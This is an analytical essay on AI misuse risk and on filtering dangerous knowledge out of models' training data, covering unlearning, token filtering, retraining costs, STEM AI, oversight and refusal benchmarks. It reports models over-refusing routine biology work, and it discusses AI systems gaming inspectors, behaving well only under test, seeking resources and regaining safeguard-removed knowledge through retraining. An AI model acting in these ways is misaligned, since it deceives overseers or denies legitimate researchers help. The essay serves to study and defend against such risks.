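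KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168. AISI said both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools.

Nobody was defending the test network, it was smaller than most company networks, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

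So the November finding that AI brings nothing novel describes what criminals had been doing with cheap models, and may not hold for the strongest ones. Defenders gain from the same abilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Still, an NCSC official expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

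### Facts, guidance and labour

An AI can add facts, guidance or labour to what a person could do alone. It supplies a fact when it tells a thief something they didn't know, such as when the museum's guards change shift. It gives guidance when it picks out the facts that matter in the thief's situation and says what to do next, for example after the thief describes a jammed lock. It supplies labour when it does the work itself, such as writing the program that disables the alarm.

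Short-answer tests mostly measure knowledge of facts and the reasoning needed to use them. The laboratory trial measured guidance much more, because both groups could find the standard facts online but the novices struggled to tell which ones applied. The AI's advice was often wrong on exactly the points where they needed it. In cyberattacks, the AI mainly contributes labour, as it did for the Yemeni group that used Claude as a team of software engineers and for the scientists who used it to draft grant applications.

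An AI can increase risk by supplying labour, which the usual measure of uplift can miss. Suppose a hacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into any one company. Working by hand, the hacker can try 20 companies a month and expect 0.02 successes. An AI that is no more skilled than the hacker but can try 20,000 companies a month raises the expected number to 20. The chance of success against each company hasn't changed, so a trial that compared hackers with and without the AI on breaking into one particular company might find no uplift. A defence that makes each break-in harder would reduce the expected number of successes in proportion.

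Withholding facts works best against a misuser who lacks a few specific ones and can't get them elsewhere. It does less to limit the guidance an AI can give, because much of the skill in guidance is general: reading a description of a problem, comparing it with similar cases and suggesting the most likely cause. It does least to limit the work an AI can do for a misuser. The programming ability that helps a criminal search for vulnerable systems is the same ability that other customers pay for, and the attacks seen in November exploited weaknesses that were already known.

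A system that can do enough work may also find facts that nobody gave it. The unintended way into AISI's simulated network wasn't in any model's training data, because the network's designers didn't know it existed.

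## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of an AI system?

The earlier comparison between a filter and a later check assumed that the filter removes 80 percent of the uplift. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much knowledge available methods remove from a model and how easily it comes back. They mostly test on stand-ins, such as medicine or published biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless, because the small models they can afford to train know too little about real weapons to give a useful result.

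A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on a topic measures how badly it predicts text about that topic. A successful method raises the loss on the unwanted topic and leaves it about the same on other topics.

### Removing knowledge after training

The older approach is unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model. A common method called RMU trains the model a little further, pushing its internal activity towards a random pattern when it reads text on the unwanted topic and leaving it unchanged on other text.

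The effect is often shallow. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English Wikipedia and applied RMU to its knowledge of biology. Only 50 steps of further training restored that knowledge to the level of a model that had never unlearned anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a related method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working under further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so someone who adapted such a model for an innocent purpose could restore the knowledge by accident.

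If training a model on unrelated text brings the knowledge back, the model probably never lost it. This kind of unlearning is therefore closer to refusal than to knowledge restriction.

### Filtering out whole documents

Pretraining data filtering avoids the problem by never teaching the model the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI, built a filter with two stages:

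1. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. A program then searched all the training data for those terms. More than 90 percent of the documents passed at this stage and needed no further review.
2. A small classifier examined each document that contained two or more of the terms. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples, including weapons-related documents and general biology that experts had labelled. If the classifier's score for a document was above a threshold, they left the document out.

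The word search takes little computing power but is imprecise, since a harmless article about crop disease could easily contain two of the terms. The classifier is meant to keep articles like that from being filtered out. Running it took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, mostly general web text followed by a smaller final set with more specialist and instructional material. For one model, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two listed terms, which removed about 8 percent of the general documents and 9 percent of the final set. For another, they used the classifier on the final set and so removed only 5 percent of it.

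The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public test of weapons-related biology. A model can score 46 percent on the original test without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scores each possible answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options. Guessing scores 25 percent on either version.

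| Score (percent) | No filter | Word search only | Classifier on the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Weapons-related biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, a broad exam | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filters hardly affected general performance. They cut the part of each weapons-knowledge score above 25 percent by 42 to 50 percent when the model could see the answer options, and by 84 to 100 percent when it couldn't. The second version of the test is probably the better guide, since models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The assumed 80 percent is therefore plausible for facts, but it may be too high for uplift, because much of the guidance an AI gives a misuser draws on general skill, which filters of this kind don't remove.

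### Filtering out single tokens

A filter that works on documents must keep or drop each one whole, so it discards a lot of harmless text and lets through short dangerous passages in documents about something else. A model can learn from such short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from the few French phrases scattered through its English training data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is a fairly severe test because the subjects overlap so much. The difficulty is that nobody has a large collection of text with every token labelled, so they had to make the labels themselves:

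1. They ran sample documents through an existing language model and broke down its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This tool finds thousands of recurring features, many of which people can describe in words, such as "references to health and medical information".
2. They had Claude sort the descriptions into medical and non-medical ones, and kept about 600 medical features.
3. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of those features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
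4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over all the training data. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" might refer to a disease or to a computer.

In the most effective version, a blank marker replaced each medical token. The researchers measured the effect as a slowdown,

slowdown = *C* ÷ *C*′

where *C* is the computing power that went into the filtered model, and *C*′ is the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering.

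The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a huge ratio can correspond to a modest difference in loss. But the exam results support the same conclusion. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse than before in biology, and did as well as before in other sciences and the humanities.

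Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering out knowledge makes a model harder to control, since a model might have to understand a dangerous question to refuse it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, while still answering ordinary questions. It apparently only had to recognise that the topic was unfamiliar. A document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

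### When the labels are wrong

Any filter misses some of what it should catch. When Rathi and Radford corrupted some of their labels on purpose, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. An operator can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more of what the model should learn.

Shilov and colleagues, in Anthropic's fellows programme, developed an alternative called selective gradient masking. They keep the unwanted text, labelled as biology, in the training data but let it change only a small reserved part of the network's parameters. After training, they set those parameters to zero, which deletes what that part had learned.

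The advantage is that unlabelled biology text, though free to change any part of the network, mostly changes the reserved part, which has already specialised in similar material. The researchers measured this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens.

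When a model was trained on Wikipedia, masking removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did while preserving the same level of general knowledge, though training took about 5 percent more computing power. The model had only 254 million parameters, and its creators describe the result as a proof of concept.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, giving each its own removable module. When only half of the training data was labelled, ordinary filtering achieved very little. The filtered model was as good at the unwanted topics as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training. The model with its modules removed was only as good as an unfiltered model at 60 percent. Masking therefore works better than filtering when labels are missing,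 but it is still far from removing all of the unwanted knowledge.

### Do the methods work on larger models?

Most of the evidence suggests that filtering training data works better for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective at every step from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found the same trend up to 5 billion. They suggest that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can learn from any text, while larger models go on to learn more specialised material, which a filter can withhold.

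Besides removing dangerous material from the training data, an operator can train the model to be worse at predicting it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them in a separate step, after every 50 ordinary training steps, that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This reduced the model's medical knowledge more than removal alone, with a much smaller effect on its knowledge of biology. It also made the medical knowledge harder to restore, and this advantage grew with the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues had earlier tried to teach a filtered model false biology, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the model's test scores.

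The models in these experiments are still very small by commercial standards. Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection AI released in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 73 times as many parameters and 43 times as much text as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

Filtering may run into trouble at that size. If a training set contains 1 million hazardous documents and a filter catches 98 percent of them, it misses 20,000. If the training set grows 40-fold and the filter stays as accurate, it misses 800,000. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in the training data. That research found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If ordinary learning works the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters.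 Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse once a model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question.

I would not read much into either extrapolation.

### Supplying the knowledge in the conversation

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if a user pastes a scientific paper containing it into the conversation, or if a search tool fetches the paper. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that non-experts should find trivial with the right paper's abstract and hard without it. Their filtered models did well when given the abstract.

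O'Brien and colleagues respond that an AI with a search tool probably gives limited uplift, because the person could have used the search tool directly. This seems to underestimate what the model adds. The novices in the Active Site trial had the whole internet, and it often wasn't enough. A model that reads the right papers and applies them to someone's particular problem adds guidance, even if every fact in its answer came from the search.

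But the test doesn't show that a filtered model could give such guidance. Picking an answer out of an abstract is mostly reading comprehension. Helping with a long project means knowing what to search for, noticing when two papers conflict, and recognising a mistake that the user hasn't mentioned. A model with no background in the subject may do all of this badly, as a bright person who had never studied biology would. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the uplift remains when a capable filtered model can search.

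Circuit breaking helps here, although it fails to erase knowledge. Models with circuit breaking did poorly on the questions even when given the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore covers a weakness of each, at least until someone changes the model. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood the combination of further training and a supplied text.

### Training the knowledge back in

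Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it on the missing material. Researchers measure how well a method for keeping knowledge out resists this by counting how many tokens of such training are needed to undo the method.

| Experiment | Parameters | Topic removed | Tokens to restore it after filtering | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology on Wikipedia | 85 to 92 million | 13 million |
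| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million | 0.15 million, on a model already filtered |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Up to 305 million | Less than a tenth as much |

The figures for filtering differ by a factor of about 3,000, mainly because the experiments measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues count correct answers to questions. Glarou and Jaggi test when the model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that learned mostly from web pages. A model can probably make much of that progress by learning how medical papers are written, without learning much medicine. Comparisons within each experiment are more informative. Filtering clearly beat unlearning in the first and third. In the second, the extra suppression during training raised the requirement from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million. This is a 20-fold improvement,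 but 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's original training text.

O'Brien and colleagues describe resistance to 10,000 steps of further training as the best anyone had achieved, but admit that it isn't much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run, which they take to be enough to restore the lost performance, costs about $50.

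Good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The test of weapons-related biology and its accompanying documents are part of a larger collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good material for retraining a model could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that truly dangerous material may be even harder to assemble. That would stop most people, but one person with the skill and the documents could retrain an open-weight model and share it with people who have neither.

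If people can use a model only through a company's website, they can't retrain it unless the company offers that as a service. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, where other safeguards are weakest, but it is also least durable there because users can retrain the model themselves.

### Working out what is missing

A capable model might also infer a withheld fact from the facts that remain. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no document had identified it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

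Models have improved a lot since then, and the strongest now solve open research problems in mathematics. Such a system could probably reconstruct a page that somebody removed from a textbook. The models that broke into AISI's simulated network have already done something comparable in hacking.

A mathematical proof follows from definitions the model already has, and a program can test an idea for breaking into a network within seconds. In biology, however, whether a particular change makes a virus spread more easily depends on how molecules behave in living cells. Several answers may fit everything the model knows, and it can't tell which is right by thinking longer. Somebody has to do an experiment, which takes a laboratory, materials and weeks of work.

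Filtering works best for specific results that few people have measured and that resemble nothing else in the literature. It does little to protect standard methods, which appear in thousands of papers on harmless organisms, or general principles that an expert could reconstruct. A filtered model might also narrow a hundred possibilities to three, which an attacker with a laboratory could then test. In that case the filter would make the attack slower and more expensive but would not prevent it.

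Experiments with image generators show that filtering can fail badly when the unwanted output needs no rare information. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that one model, trained without any images that a classifier had labelled unsafe, still produced unsafe images 16.6 percent of the time, and that further training on exclusively safe images raised this to 25.3 percent. An unsafe picture is largely a new combination of things that appear in safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering language models' training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests. Their own filtered models, unlike the image generators, did not regain the missing knowledge after harmless training.

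A model that has to infer a dangerous fact will usually reason about it at length, and Rathi and Radford point out that this gives an operator's classifiers more to detect than a short answer from memory would. This helps only if the operator can see the reasoning, so it doesn't help with open-weight models running on somebody else's computer.

### Models trained on proteins and genomes

Some of the best evidence on inference comes from models that never read ordinary text. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden parts of the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, much as a language model predicts words. Researchers use it to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Other models learn from whole genomes. Developers often publish these models' parameters, and the same predictions that help with vaccines might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

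The usual safeguard has been to filter the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested how well this works by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available data and some without viral proteins. The broadest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out 4.8 percent of the entries.

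Filtering made every model worse at predicting hidden parts of viral protein sequences but barely changed performance on other proteins. The largest models also became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The score for this task measures how well the predictions rank mutations against laboratory measurements, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Filtering lowered the score by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 at 650 million, with no clear effect on smaller models.

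Most of the damage was to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models had performed best on this family. Predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and this type of model is rather poor at viruses even without filtering.

The models mostly could not infer the missing information. When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families, so data on other viruses was a poor substitute. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that biology has to be learned from data.

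Another of their tests, however, suggests that further training can restore much of the ability that filtering removes. They took a filtered model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, but its lead doesn't make the filtered model any less useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

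The same caution applies to the finding that filtering works better on larger models. Scores on viral mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest protein model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 with it. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, but the filtered models still improved. A large filtered model could in principle contain more knowledge of a withheld subject than a small unfiltered one.

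Putting the viral data back undid the filtering almost completely. This cost no more than about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model, and most of the necessary sequences are public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. They measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, and nobody yet has a way to convert that into a risk of harm.

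### What developers do now

Most leading AI companies filter their training data in some way. Rathi and Radford cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Shilov and colleagues add Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers have also published an experiment in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

It is hard to find out how thoroughly any company filters hazardous knowledge out of the models it releases. Even when a company says it filters "harmful content", the term can also mean pornography, abuse or personal information. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* likewise reported that the documents companies publish with their models often omit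 the amount of data filtered and the computing power spent on filtering. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open were more open and said which kinds of virus they had left out.

Reflection AI released Beam, a large open-weight model, without this safeguard. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering of personal data and sexually explicit content, and describes detection tailored to individual harms as future work. The company did test Beam for help with biological and chemical weapons, and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of them on average, but anyone who downloads it can try to remove that behaviour with further training.

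## Which knowledge would have to be withheld, and what is lost with it?

Most of the filters described so far remove material on medicine, viruses or hacking, because their builders wanted to stop people from misusing the system. Researchers who worry more about an AI's own goals have instead proposed withholding knowledge about people and about the AI itself.

### Withholding knowledge of people

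In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argue for more work on advanced AI that lacks human models, meaning knowledge of how people think, feel and behave. One reason is that human models can make the system's work harder to check. In their example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before it is built. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good to them probably is good, but if it knows what impresses them, it may have found a design that impresses them and works badly. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

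Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter:

P(good | passes) = P(passes | good) × P(good) ÷ P(passes)

Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the inspectors pass 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. A design that passes then has a 90 percent chance of being good. If the AI's knowledge of the inspectors gets 60 percent of the bad designs through, that chance falls to 60 percent. Training the AI towards answers people approve of is enough to cause this, even if the AI doesn't want anything.

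Another reason is that a bug could reverse an AI's objective, so that it seeks what it should avoid. An AI meant to solve puzzles would become bad at puzzles, but one whose objective describes what people value would pursue what they hate. OpenAI's researchers once made this mistake while training an early language model on human ratings. While they slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, because the raters had been told to give such text very low scores.

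Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation. To hide its activities, an AI would need to predict what its operators might overlook and how they would react. Kumar and Garrabrant describe modelling people as "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could turn modelling into manipulation. Similar reasoning applies to an AI's knowledge of itself. To behave well only during tests, it has to know that it is an AI and that somebody is testing it.

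These arguments are not presented as decisive. A transit system serves people, so even describing the task tells the AI something about them. It is also hard to specify what we want from an AI that knows nothing about what people want.

### Training only on science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a system built on this idea. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use tools to inspect its internal workings and make sure it never thinks about anything else, including its developers, its computer and its own training.

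STEM AI is almost the reverse of Bengio's Scientist AI, which learns a great deal about people because it has to explain why they say what they say, but is meant to have no goals. Hubinger allows that a sufficiently capable STEM AI might well develop goals that conflict with ours. He hopes that its ignorance of people would make such goals easier to prevent and leave it much less able to trick us. One weakness he sees is that a system that thinks only about science could still create another system that thinks about other things.

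Such a system could be enormously valuable. Hubinger mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses. But it couldn't help researchers make later AI systems safe for people, because its own safety depends on never thinking about people. He fears that its inventions could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any safer. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly write that giving everyone, or even a few people, access to a superintelligent system that doesn't encode their values would not obviously lead to a future that realises those values.

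### A system that is useful to a poisoner

A STEM AI that knew chemistry and biology thoroughly but nothing about people would be very bad at persuading an operator to give it more freedom. It would still give a precise answer to a poisoner who asked how much of a drug would stop a heart, because it would treat the question as ordinary pharmacology.

An AI without knowledge of human behaviour could not tell the poisoner how to win the victim's trust or what story to tell the police. That would hardly matter, because the poisoner is a person and already understands people fairly well. Users bring this knowledge along with their goals, so removing it from the AI mostly takes away something a misuser can supply.

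| What the system knows | If the system had harmful goals | If a user has harmful goals |
|---|---|---|
| Science, but not people | Could invent dangerous things, but would struggle to deceive its operator | Helps a poisoner much more than a fraudster |
| People, but not hazardous science | Could deceive and persuade, but would struggle to make a weapon | Helps a fraudster much more than a poisoner |
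| Both | Could do either | Helps both |
| Neither | Could do little | Helps neither, and is of little use to anyone else |

Narrow versions of the first kind of system already exist. The protein and genome models discussed earlier contain no knowledge about people. Nobody expects a protein model to persuade anyone to release it from a laboratory, but developers filter viruses out of its training data because a user might misuse the model.

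The two fears conflict only partly. An AI that wanted to harm people could also use hazardous science, so someone who fears the AI's own goals has some reason to withhold that as well. The conflict arises because STEM AI depends on keeping the science. An operator who withheld both kinds of knowledge would still have a system that could do mathematics, physics and much of engineering, but it would be of little use to a doctor.

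An AI's ignorance of people may also protect us only up to a point. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a discussion with Garrabrant that he mostly accepted the case for STEM AI when the system is somewhat smarter than people, but was much more afraid of a far smarter one. If that system had goals, it would probably want resources, which would give it a reason to study whoever controlled them, and it might learn about people very quickly.

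### Recognising misuse

Withholding knowledge of either people or poisons would make it harder for the system to recognise misuse. A toxicologist, a crime novelist and a poisoner can all ask about the same drug. The clues to what they want are usually human ones, such as a bitter remark about a spouse or an odd interest in what a coroner would notice. A system without a model of human behaviour would miss these clues. If it understood people but not poisons, it might notice the bitterness and still not realise that two harmless-sounding ingredients are dangerous together.

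Rathi and Radford's filtered model could refuse medical questions just because the topic was unfamiliar, but that method works only if the operator is willing to refuse the whole topic. A system that has to help a toxicologist and stop a poisoner needs knowledge of what makes one answer more dangerous than another.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. The testers tried 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

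LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that most refusals came from separate filters that screened requests before the model could consider them. The filters seemed to react to words such as "pathogen", which are common in legitimate virology, and could miss a danger hidden in a protein structure file. Models that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91, so stricter models were little better at telling the two apart.

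The comparison is harsher than everyday use would be, because the specialists deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks. A clumsy misuser might use those words, but someone who knows enough to avoid them is more likely to succeed, so it is most important for a check to catch requests like these.

The testers also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 percent. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks, not counting those by the filter, rose from 4 to 20 percent. LatchBio calls the estimates preliminary because the filters left few decisions for the models to make. So far, they suggest that asking for a judgment made GPT-5.5 more cautious but not much better at distinguishing hazardous tasks from routine ones.

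Even an AI that understood people very well might not be able to tell a user's purpose, because people lie. Koblentz wanted to know things about the scientists in Anthropic's cases, such as who funded them, that people can check without the AI. So an AI's limited knowledge of people would matter less if an operator admitted only users whose identity and work an institution had already confirmed.

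### Human models and oversight

Shah raised a related difficulty about the people who supervise an AI. If they judge only its results, such as whether a proof is correct, their feedback may reveal little about them. But they may also want to judge how it reached those results, to catch reasoning that looks deceptive or reckless. That feedback contains a lot of human judgement, so an AI trained on it will learn about the people who gave it. Avoiding human models therefore tends to rule out a form of supervision that could make the AI considerably safer.

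He thought the size of the problem depended on the task. Supervising a physics system's reasoning might teach the system much more about people than it would otherwise learn, whereas a marketing system would learn about them anyway.

Garrabrant replied that ignorance of people makes a different kind of supervision easier. He was pessimistic about distinguishing a system that models people for good reasons from one that models them to manipulate them, but thought it might be feasible to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people at all. An overseer could then treat any thought about people as a warning sign. The disagreement is largely about how well researchers will learn to read an AI's reasoning. If they can recognise manipulation directly, Shah's approach gives up much less. If they can only recognise broad topics, Garrabrant's has a real advantage.

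This advantage doesn't extend to misuse. The system's thoughts while answering the poisoner would be about pharmacology, just as its overseer expects.

### A separate checker

An operator could divide the work between two systems. The first would have knowledge of science but not of people. The second would have knowledge of people and hazards, and would read every question and answer and reply only "allow" or "block". Users would get the science, but they could never ask the second system to explain anything about people or hazards.

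For this to work, the operator must be careful about what the science system learns from the checker. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that people who reject flawed outputs and then adjust the system gradually select for outputs that fool them. They think this pressure is weaker than that on a system that models people directly. Training the science system on thousands of the checker's verdicts would strengthen the pressure and also teach the system something about human judgement.

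The checker's verdicts could also help a misuser. Someone who submits a list of ideas and sees which ones it blocks has learned which ones are dangerous. If the checker never made mistakes, and each question covered half of the remaining possibilities, 20 answers would be enough to pick out one possibility from

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Real checkers make mistakes, and an operator would probably notice a user who kept getting blocked. Still, an operator who relies on a checker has to watch for patterns across many questions.

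The checker also needs about as much scientific knowledge as the system it is checking, or it will miss the hazards that *BioSecBench-Refusal* hid. So the operator has only moved the dangerous knowledge into a system that users can't question freely. That may work well for a company that runs both systems on its own computers, but it works poorly for an open-weight model, because a misuser can download the science system and leave the checker out. Publishing the checker as well would only give misusers access to the knowledge in it.

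People who fear the AI's own goals may also dislike the arrangement, because the checker combines the two kinds of knowledge that they and others would rather keep apart. But its one-word answers would limit what it could do with that knowledge.

### What researchers, doctors and defenders lose

Most of the evidence about what legitimate users lose comes from refusals, which researchers notice at once. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a researcher asked several models about a way to remove human cells' DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to identify an infection from the DNA that remains. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, and a molecular biologist gave its report 75 percent. The best open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each got 85 percent, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.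 The test had only one question and one examiner, but in this case the refusal inconvenienced a legitimate user and would hardly have slowed a misuser, who could have asked DeepSeek.

*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes its writer's response to the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine. The writer asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance on an established design method, ran into the safeguards, and now asks whether a model could "deduce a good intention". Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer at American Wetware, calls his daily experience with the leading models "one of frustration". Boyle has a stake in the matter because he helped develop the benchmark that LatchBio describes, but the high refusal rates on routine tasks support him. SecureBio argues that the danger from AI is serious, but it also accepts in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with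 BioTIER* that a model that refuses whenever it is in doubt could affect clinicians and frustrate students and teachers.

Withholding knowledge might harm these people less than refusals do, or it might harm them more. A careful filter could remove a few dangerous details and still let the model answer the questions about DNA that Claude sometimes refused. But an operator can switch off refusals for a hospital it trusts, while it can't restore knowledge the model never learned unless it keeps a second, unfiltered model. A doctor who gets a refusal also knows to look elsewhere, but a model with a gap in its knowledge may give a confident wrong answer, which is worse in an emergency. A doctor treating an unknown poisoning has to work out the substance from the symptoms, which requires the same facts about substances and their effects that a poisoner would use.

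Defenders against epidemics face a similar loss. When researchers trained the genome model Evo 2 on the human viruses that its developers had left out, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity. A vaccine developer would want these predictions, even though the result looks like a warning to someone worried about weapons. Software developers would lose out too, since they look for the same flaws as criminals. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that people should pay at least as much attention to how AI can help biosecurity as to how it threatens it.

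Restriction applies to every user of a model alike. If one in 10,000 people who want a certain fact would misuse it, withholding the fact denies it to 9,999 legitimate users for each misuser, however well the filter works. The only way to reduce this loss is to choose carefully which facts to withhold.

### Grading the data by danger

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep restrictions narrow by sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI could learn from them. Each level adds controls to those of the levels below it. Despite the similar names, these levels don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels.

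| Level | What an AI could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biology | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users whose access is managed and logged |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a confirmed identity |
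| 3 | What makes viruses that could infect people spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | Users who have also passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that someone had checked for danger. They couldn't take away the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already study patients' records this way, though not to train large AI models.

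According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, in which the paper's co-author Jassi Pannu discussed the plan, it would restrict about 1 percent of biological data. For some virologists, that would include most of what they work on. How much this would hinder them depends on how quickly they could get access. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at America's National Institutes of Health can take months to consider requests for genetic data, and that researchers find it difficult or impossible to appeal. They therefore want guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and public money for secure computers that small laboratories could use. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

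Scientists might even gain from managed access. Judd (2026) writes in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that American biological data are scattered among incompatible collections, which already holds back research, and proposes managed access as part of the remedy. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise expect common standards to improve the data that legitimate developers use.

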